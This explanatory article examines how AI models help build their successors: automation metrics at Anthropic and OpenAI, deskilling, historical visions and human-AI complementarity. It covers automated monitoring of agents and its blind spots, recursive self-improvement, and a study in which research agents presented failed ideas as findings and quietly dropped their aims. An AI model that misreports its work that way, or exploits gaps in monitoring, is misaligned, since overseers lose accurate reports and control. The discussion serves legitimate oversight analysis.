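# Human-AI collaboration when each generation of AI helps build the next

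## What does it mean for one AI generation to help build the next?

A large language model is a program that writes text and computer code. Its behaviour comes mostly from training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its output fits many examples and grades. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release a more capable model every few months. An AI generation is a model, or family of models, that a stronger successor replaces. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of building each new generation. They now give part of that work to existing models, and each new model then helps build the next, a cycle called the generation loop.

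AI R&D is the research and engineering by which people make and improve AI systems, including research on their safety. It differs from other fields that use AI because a flaw that goes unnoticed can end up in the tool that does the next round of the work. A flawed AI summary in a law office, by contrast, spoils one case file. The people who should catch flaws in AI R&D also often check for them with the same family of tools.

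### From idea to release

A company that wants to release a new model next year starts with ideas, such as a different way of handling long documents or a new mix of training data. Researchers usually have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so someone has to choose which ones to pursue. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of the process with this choice. It cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of model performance), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

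Next an engineer tests the chosen idea by writing code that trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. An agent can write and debug this code. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. The experiment also needs data. Some of it comes from books and web pages, and some is synthetic, meaning that an existing model wrote it. Examples of synthetic data include practice problems with worked solutions and conversations that show how to decline a dangerous request. Chan and colleagues note that synthetic data is becoming more important to AI R&D.

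A small experiment may take only one command to run, but a full training run uses thousands of chips. Machines fail, or the numbers drift in a way that ruins the model unless someone steps in. Chan and colleagues write that people monitor large runs using rules of thumb and improvised interventions. They say AI systems could help with this, but there is little data on how well.

The model that comes out of this run can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. So it attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks whether code runs, or an earlier model with a list of criteria. Developers then test the model for ability and dangerous behaviour before release. An earlier model can write the questions, play the part of the user, mark the answers,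 and look for patterns across thousands of them. People read the results and decide whether to release the model.

### Three routes into the successor

Earlier models can therefore influence the next model at every stage of its development. They do so in three ways, and each creates a different problem for a person who wants to check their work.

One route is through code and infrastructure, which includes the training software, the programs that move data between machines, and the monitoring. None of this becomes part of the new model, but it can still affect what the model learns, as when a bug drops every tenth document. This work can at least be checked, since engineers can read the code and run tests on it.

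Training data and grades shape the new model more directly. If an older model writes the practice solutions, the new model imitates its habits along with its answers. If the older model grades the new model's attempts, training pushes the new model towards the older model's standard of a good answer. Anyone can read a single solution, but there may be millions, and the fault that matters may be a slight bias across all of them that can't be seen in any one.

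Research decisions leave the least evidence to inspect. Suppose a model ranks forty proposed experiments and the team runs the top five. Skipping the other thirty-five also shapes the next model, but no file records what they would have shown. Judging such a ranking takes research taste, a sense of which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. In *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own practice, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says taste is one of the things people still do better than AI "for now".

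### Assistance, delegation and recursive self-improvement

On any of these routes, the AI can do a little of the work or all of it. According to Anthropic's timeline, between 2023 and 2025 people asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their own text editors. This is assistance, where the person does the task and gets help with parts of it. Today's agents work by delegation under supervision, where a person sets the goal and accepts or rejects the result, while the agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

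Delegated tasks vary in how much they leave the worker to decide. Anthropic illustrates this with the tasks it gives its own staff as they gain experience. A beginner gets a specific fault to fix, such as an export button that doesn't work. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and must work out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude can now find the method when people supply the goal, but that large gaps remain in its choice of goals. Supervision varies just as widely, from rerunning an experiment to approving it after a glance at a summary.

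Recursive self-improvement is the limiting case, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without people. In a piece co-written by Jack Clark, Anthropic wrote "we are not there yet" and called the outcome "not inevitable". According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (4 June 2026), Clark argued that it was the likely next step.

Others use the term more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay from Eric Drexler's newsletter, describes a "systemic" version that is already under way, in which people arrange and direct many specialised tools that each remove some friction from research. One way to tell the strict sense from the loose one is to ask whether a better model would still come out if everybody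 at the company went home. The loose sense also covers cases where it would not, because people are still part of the loop from one generation to the next.

### Over-reliance, deskilling, unformed skill and dependence

Anthropic describes delegating a repair to Claude after a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. In Anthropic's account, the repair went smoothly. The variations below are invented, and each introduces a problem.

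Over-reliance means accepting AI output that one should have rejected or checked. Suppose the engineer is an expert who still repairs runs by hand every week. Late one night, the agent reports that it has found the flag that caused the crash, the jobs restart, and she closes the ticket. But the flag only exposed a fault in the data loading, and the model now trains on some documents twice. She had the skill to notice this and to do the whole repair herself, but she didn't check, even though a mistake in a run this large would be serious. If she had examined the reproduced crash and tested the repaired jobs before accepting the fix, that would have been ordinary reliance, even if the fix later turned out to be wrong.

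Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. After a year of giving every crash to the agent, the same engineer has forgotten which logs to read first and would need a week for what used to take her two days. But she knows she is rusty and has a colleague test each fix, so she isn't over-relying on the agent. She also isn't dependent on it, provided the project can wait a week.

Some deskilling is harmless. AI Prospects describes how researchers once had to derive gradients by hand for each new family of models, to work out which way to adjust each parameter during training. Theano and later programs automated this, which allowed far more people to train neural networks. Hardly anyone needs the old skill now, because the software calculates gradients reliably. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software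 than they could in machine-level code and still have it behave roughly as they intend. An agent's diagnosis of a crash is not yet that reliable, so someone must still be able to judge it.

A newcomer who joined the team last spring has never traced a crash himself, because the agent has handled every one since he arrived. This is an unformed skill, one he never acquired because AI did the work that would have taught it. Unlike someone who has been deskilled, he wouldn't benefit from a refresher course, since he has no earlier skill to restore. He doesn't over-rely on the agent, though, because a senior colleague tests each fix with him before it goes in. If the agent disappeared, he could follow the team's written procedure and restart the run from the last saved copy, which wastes a day of computing but counts as an acceptable repair.

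A person or organisation is dependent on AI when they could not do the work acceptably without it. This can happen even if nobody has forgotten how to do the work. For example, a team's engineers might all practise by hand and check every fix, but because agents make repairs quick, the company runs more experiments until four crashes of this size arrive each week. With the agent, each repair takes two hours, so all four take one working day. By hand, they take eight to twelve working days. If the team has to work by hand and can spare only one engineer, the backlog grows every week until the research stops.

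These conditions can reinforce one another. An engineer who stops checking gets less practice and becomes worse at checking. This weakens oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it. Their term "oversight gap" refers to the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The gap can widen while everyone's skills stay the same, if agents produce more code and experiments for the same reviewers to read.

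### Two early pictures of the loop

People proposed sharing intellectual work with machines before machines could do much of it. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to keep a record of his working hours. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed giving this clerical work to computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle very unlikely situations. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models and test them against data.

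He expected this pair to work much more effectively than a man alone. That is a weaker claim than complementarity, which means that people and AI together do better than either alone. In 1960 the difference hardly mattered, because a machine alone could compete with a person at only a few narrow tasks.

Licklider conceded the distant future to machines but expected a "fairly long interim" of partnership between people and computers first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

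Licklider also saw that people could remain in a system without being partners in it. The designers of some large control systems of his day had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so the human operators mainly did the tasks that had proved infeasible to automate. Licklider suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and said they were not symbiotic. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge based a well-known critique of automation on much the same observation.

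Licklider's scientist uses the computer to do science. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, added a loop in which programmers use their tools to build better ones. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) asked whom to equip first with interactive computers, and he chose programmers. One of his nine reasons was that a program can be rigorously tested by whether it works. Another was that his own research needed programs, so making programmers better would speed it up. He wanted a group of four to six people to build tools for their own programming, then use those tools to build the next ones. The researchers would be making "better tools for a class to which they themselves belong".

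Engelbart planned for people to change along with their tools. He counted training among the four means by which people extend their abilities, together with artifacts, language and methods of work. In a later passage quoted on service-science.info, he compared a shovel with a bulldozer. Both help a person dig, but the bulldozer helps more and takes more training to use well. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, his laboratory applied the plan to NLS, the interactive computer system it built in the 1960s. The researchers immediately used each new tool and working method in their own work, aiming to "augment rather than automate".

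Engelbart (1992), in *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, called the strategy bootstrapping and described it with a little mathematics. Let A be an organisation's ordinary work, B the work of improving A, and C the work of improving B. Money spent on A raises capability once. Money spent on B raises the rate at which A improves, which is the first derivative of capability over time. Money spent on C raises the rate at which that rate grows, the second derivative. It is bootstrapping in the strict sense when B and C also use their own products. An AI company that sells a coding agent, trains the next model with it and then has the agent improve its research methods does all of this at once. However, Engelbart asked for explicit attention to the "co-evolution" of a Tool System and a Human System, and such a company can improve its Tool System without improving its Human System.

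Irving John Good, a British statistician, described a loop with no Human System in it. He lectured on the subject in Los Angeles in October 1962, the same month as Engelbart's report, according to the author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers often date to 1965, by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine.

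I. J. Good, whom Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

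Good's definition removes people from this loop, because a machine that surpasses them in every intellectual activity also surpasses them at checking designs. Under his proviso, people learn from the machine how to control it. The explosion also requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, which the definition doesn't guarantee. The definition leaves out the period before such a machine exists, when AI does some of the design work better than people and some of it worse.

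The generation loop belongs to that period. It still has people in it, but that isn't enough to make it Engelbart's loop, in which each turn is supposed to make the people more capable as well as the tools. The engineer with the crashed training jobs will get a stronger agent with the next generation whether or not she learned anything from the last repair. If she learns nothing, and stays because some parts of the job still can't be automated, she is working in what Licklider called a humanly extended machine.

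## Which parts of AI development have people handed to AI?

AI researchers expected coding to be automated first. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with researchers, conducted for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in the field. The researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they predicted better coding assistance and agents that code on their own. That is roughly what happened, and it changed programmers' daily work.

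When programmers copied code snippets from chatbots, they had to work out what to ask for, paste the answer into the right file, run the program, and copy any error message back to the chatbot. From 2025, according to Anthropic's timeline, coding agents could write and edit files themselves, sometimes a whole file at a time, so the programmer's job became reading proposed changes and deciding whether to keep them. With today's agents, a programmer can set a goal in the morning and come back to finished work without having seen any of the steps.

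The tasks have grown much longer. Anthropic says that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. Both figures are the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Someone who gives Claude Opus 4.6 a twelve-hour task of this kind should expect it to fail about half the time, and needs to be able to tell whether it did.

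### How much of the code AI writes

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent. The company's leaders have also cited figures of 90 per cent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines, and because some of the remaining code comes from older kinds of software that generate code automatically, not from people.

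Google has also reported that AI generated a growing share of its new code, rising from 25 to 50 and then 75 per cent. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Google writes software for maps, phones and advertising as well as for AI. Its percentage therefore reflects programming at a large technology company more than AI R&D.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity. Ten lines can be worth more than a thousand that do the same job, and an AI agent can easily write the longer version. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

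Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much people have stopped doing, either. If an engineer's output rose eightfold from 2024 and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent would be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. That is an upper limit, because Claude's share was above 80 per cent and some of the rest was produced automatically. Still, both figures could be true even if engineers typed as much code as before. Some clearly don't, such as the Anthropic employee who wrote that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

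Part of the growth in Claude's share of the code comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it took no task away from anyone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the fixes estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, and Anthropic cites them as an example of such work.

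Knowing who wrote the code also doesn't establish who made the decisions. Claude gets credit for the same number of lines whether an engineer specified every function and had Claude type them or asked for a faster data loader and accepted whatever Claude produced.

### A scale for how much people hand over

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a way to tell those two engineers apart. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, which economists use to estimate which jobs automation will affect. Its closest job to AI researcher includes tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That description covers nearly everything an AI engineer does, so it can't be used to track which parts of the work have changed.

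Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and other jobs, analysing results, and communicating them. It split a task in two when AI might plausibly take over the halves at very different times. It also divided tasks that call for research taste more finely than the rest, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

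They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it they thought current AI does. One task on the list is monitoring a training run. In the invented case below, the model's error starts to climb at two in the morning when it should be falling.

| Level | What AI contributes | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Watches the charts, spots the rise, finds the cause and restarts the run from an earlier copy |
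| 1, marginal | An occasional convenience | Does all of the above, but asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar log message means |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task | Has a model plot the error for each source of data, reads the plots and works out the cause |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Tells an agent to test one batch of data, then a slower learning rate, and decides what the two results mean together |
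| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Asks an agent to keep the run healthy overnight, reads its diagnosis, and approves or corrects the restart it proposes |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing, and may learn of the problem only from a log |

The engineer's knowledge changes most between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 she picks the tests, so she knows which explanations they ruled out and which ones nobody tested. At level 4 she gets a finished diagnosis. Under Epoch AI's definition, the person supervises, corrects the course of the work and approves the output, but she doesn't have to understand it. The task is at level 4 whether she spends an hour going through the evidence or approves the restart from her phone.

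Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better ways to make them. The list also describes how people do AI research now. An agent may not need a memo summarising its findings for colleagues, for instance, if it can share them another way. If AI systems made progress using methods that no human researcher uses, those methods would not be on the list.

### What Claude "leads" at Anthropic

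In September 2026 Anthropic used this scale to measure its own AI R&D. It built a prototype, the R&D Automation Index, by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The share of the company's AI R&D work that Claude "leads" (level 4) rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or level 4. About 26 per cent was at level 4, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3, where a person directs the work closely and puts the pieces together. Close direction was therefore still the norm in August. Anthropic found no area at level 5, where Claude would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution and put it into use without a person.

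Work at level 4 starts with a request from a person, but news coverage sometimes made AI's role sound larger. The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could lead readers to think that Claude sets the direction for a quarter of the company's research.

There are several reasons for caution about the 26 per cent figure. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the difficulties Anthropic concedes, along with the lack of any standard method. Work records are also better at showing who asked for something and who produced it than how carefully anyone read it. And because the scale moves in whole steps, if many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the agents would have moved them all up at once. The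 rise probably reflects a real change, but the amount of work Claude leads did not necessarily grow twenty-six-fold.

People have also handed some safety research to AI. Mint reports that during one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D, and about 12 per cent of the computing power for the AI-driven part of that R&D. These figures cover only one week, and computing power is a weak measure of effort because some safety research depends more on human thought than on chips.

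METR, an outside group, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews, and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous AI contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* likewise reports that human researchers remain in control, though METR saw "some signs" that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

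In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is consistent with the 26 per cent figure, because repairing a broken test and finding a better training method both count as work. Claude could lead about a quarter of the work without leading any of the parts that matter most to the next model.

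Outsiders can check METR's reasoning only to a limited extent. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make checking harder but argues that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

METR has been sceptical of what staff report about their own use of AI. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's survey of how its staff use models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In November, METR gave equally little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated how much faster AI made them.

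### What OpenAI's agents do, and how often people step in

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

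Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the count.

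Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of computing on agents per day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A few people running many agents at once could account for much of the 3.1, so that figure is a poor guide to an ordinary researcher's day.

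OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

AI's growing technical help has changed how people at OpenAI work together. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. An employee at Anthropic described the same change. Colleagues there had relied on small favours, such as helping someone get a script to run. Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but the employee called each favour it replaces "a lost bid for human collaboration".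 People in AI development now help each other less in these ways, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure.

High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output at OpenAI. That is consistent with the company's statement that people set its research priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stating a decision takes few of them. For example, an agent that writes five thousand lines of code and then recommends dropping the project has used almost all of its tokens on code.

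How often people intervene is a more direct sign of how much they still do during a task. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over the last six months involved at least one human intervention.

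Anthropic staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic and OpenAI count successes differently, so this figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's result, which looks much worse. If a researcher notices halfway through that the agent is testing the wrong dataset and tells it so, and the agent then finishes the job, OpenAI can count that as a success with one intervention. Anthropic would count it as a failure, because a session succeeds only if Claude did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic also had a model, in this case Claude, judge the sessions.

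When people intervene less often, the agents may need less help, or people may be watching less closely and missing moments when they should have stepped in. The intervention rate alone is not enough to determine which is true. That would require someone to check the finished work separately, without relying on the agent's account of it.

In *Steps of AI Adoption* (July 2026), Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, describes this as leading to management by exception, in which people attend only to cases that have been flagged as unusual. Anthropic already monitors its agents in much this way. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a program screened every action before it ran. According to Mint, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about fifty cases a week reached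 a person.

Those systems look for dangerous behaviour, not research mistakes, so the fifty cases don't measure how much of Claude's work people check. But they do give an idea of how small a part of the activity people can look at with that many agents running. Software chooses which part. The weakness of managing by exception is that a wrong result that looks ordinary doesn't get flagged.

### What people still do

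Choosing what to work on is the clearest example of a part people have kept. In April 2026 Anthropic published what it called its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over a total of 800 hours, agents working in parallel proposed hypotheses, tested them in experiments they designed themselves, shared their findings and tried again. But people had picked the problem and written the rubric that scored the answers, and the method the agents arrived at didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Progress on this problem was also unusually easy to score, whereas most decisions about what a company should study next are harder to judge.

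Ordinary users divide work with AI in the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Because the study covered users in general rather than AI developers, it can only suggest how work is divided inside a laboratory, but the finding matches what both companies say about their own staff.

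People also judge results and whether an approach has become a dead end, although models are getting better at suggesting the next step. People still review code, but at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can be merged. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up a system, pause work on it or release it.

People also take back work that the agents can't finish. They steer long tasks that go off course, and have to take over when something fails in an unexpected way. One Anthropic employee wrote that on good days everything is automated and nothing they do seems to matter, but on other days everything breaks, they don't understand why, and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

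## Does a person in the loop improve the result or slow it down?

A researcher working with an AI agent can do better than she would alone but worse than the agent would without her. Whether people improve AI research therefore depends on the comparison. Many studies compare the pair with the unaided person, which shows whether AI helps people. Complementarity is a harder test, because the pair must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The comparison with AI alone was unnecessary when AI could do little research by itself, but it matters now that an AI developer could leave the person out of some tasks.

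### When a pair beats both of its members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 usable comparisons between them. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that could classify or predict but not write text or code, so the results don't describe today's agents. They are still the best evidence on what makes a pairing work.

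The experiments used different scoring systems, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). Human-AI pairs scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever partner did better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, the pair would score about six points higher than the person alone and about two points lower than the better partner alone.

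The losses came from decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, pairs slightly outperformed the better partner alone (g = 0.19). The 34 comparisons on creation tasks were too few to distinguish this gain from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The result depended more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs did better than either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that gave people the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and pairs 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 per cent,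 but people scored only 55 per cent and pairs 69 per cent. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the whole analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

When each generation of AI helps build the next, the AI partner improves every few months while the person changes slowly. A collaboration that helps on a task this year could therefore hurt on the same task next year, even if the person has not become worse at it.

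Generative AI has not removed the problem. An October 2026 update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative systems. It pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found that human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the pairs fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone. This larger shortfall isn't evidence of a decline from the earlier −0.23, because the margins of error overlap and the studies are almost entirely different.

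Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That fits the earlier explanation, since a person with her own part doesn't have to guess when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

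AI research differs from the tasks in most of these experiments. A project can run for months and may succeed only if a person and an AI work together, whereas the 2024 analysis left out tasks that neither could do alone. Evidence from AI research itself is much more limited but more directly relevant.

### Research where a score shows who is ahead

Agents do best when they can try something, get a score and try again. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend on how slow the starting code was, but the comparison with the person holds, and a person can add little to this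 task while the agent is working.

Anthropic's project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one also scored methods, by how much of a performance gap they recovered. The gap ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that brought the strong model to 70 per cent would recover half of the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the actual gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent for about $18,000 of computing.

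The contest was unequal, since the agents' 800 hours were perhaps ten times what two people work in a week. A high score on the small version of a problem is also worth much less if the method doesn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, as happened here, and somebody has to think of testing whether it does.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could reduce ten known kinds of model misbehavior, such as sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, got a score on several benchmarks and started again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on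 models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also gave 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat them on all seven. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact.

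Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to run and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. The team also tried something closer to collaboration, with 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea and could drop it later. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. Starting from a human idea made no difference to the final scores.

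In a smaller trial, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 apply the same approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the model came close to the released version's scores on the ten failures. The trial is an example of one model training another to behave better, but it measured only those ten failures, a small part of how a company needs a model to behave.

### Research where nobody has a score

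Much research happens before there is a way to score the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for AI models, and further credit for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

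The agents did all the engineering without help, and both papers failed, scoring 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 overall. At first the agents proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and when the ideas failed, they presented the failure as a finding. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with time left and more than half of the credit unspent.

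The agents also had plenty of warning, because they sent drafts to AI reviewers that never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the results they had, whereas a researcher might have designed a new experiment.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same question themselves, which could make them prefer their own approach. Still, neither score was close to acceptance, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures recurred. The agents that wrote the two papers ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as did the agents that beat 28 researchers, but their task was different. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance what counted as success,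 while the agents writing the papers had to work that out.

Anthropic tested smaller judgements of the same kind. It found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, had the better step 51 per cent of the time, rising to 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

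The researcher was known to have chosen badly at these moments, so her choices were easier to beat than usual. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a model's advice won 64 per cent of the time when a researcher's own idea was bad and 20 per cent when it was good, always taking that advice would leave her better off only if more than two-thirds of her ideas were bad. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could see what followed from the researcher's choice but had to guess what would have followed from the model's.

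The researcher and the AI could do better together than either would alone if she took its advice only when she had gone wrong. To do that, she must suspect a mistake before she knows how the session ends, which is the same skill that made the bird identifiers useful.

### Why the remaining human steps cost more each time

A person in the loop takes time even when they improve the result. Amdahl's law, from computing, gives the overall speedup when one part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

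Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go to coding and testing and 20 to choosing the experiment and judging the results. Agents take over the coding and testing and do it ten times faster, in 8 hours, while people still do the rest. The project now takes 28 hours, so it is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents needed no time, the people's work would still take 20 hours, so the project could be at most five times faster.

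| Speed of the agents' part | Agents do 80% of the work | Agents do 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 10 times faster | 28 hours (3.6 times faster overall) | 19 hours (5.3 times) |
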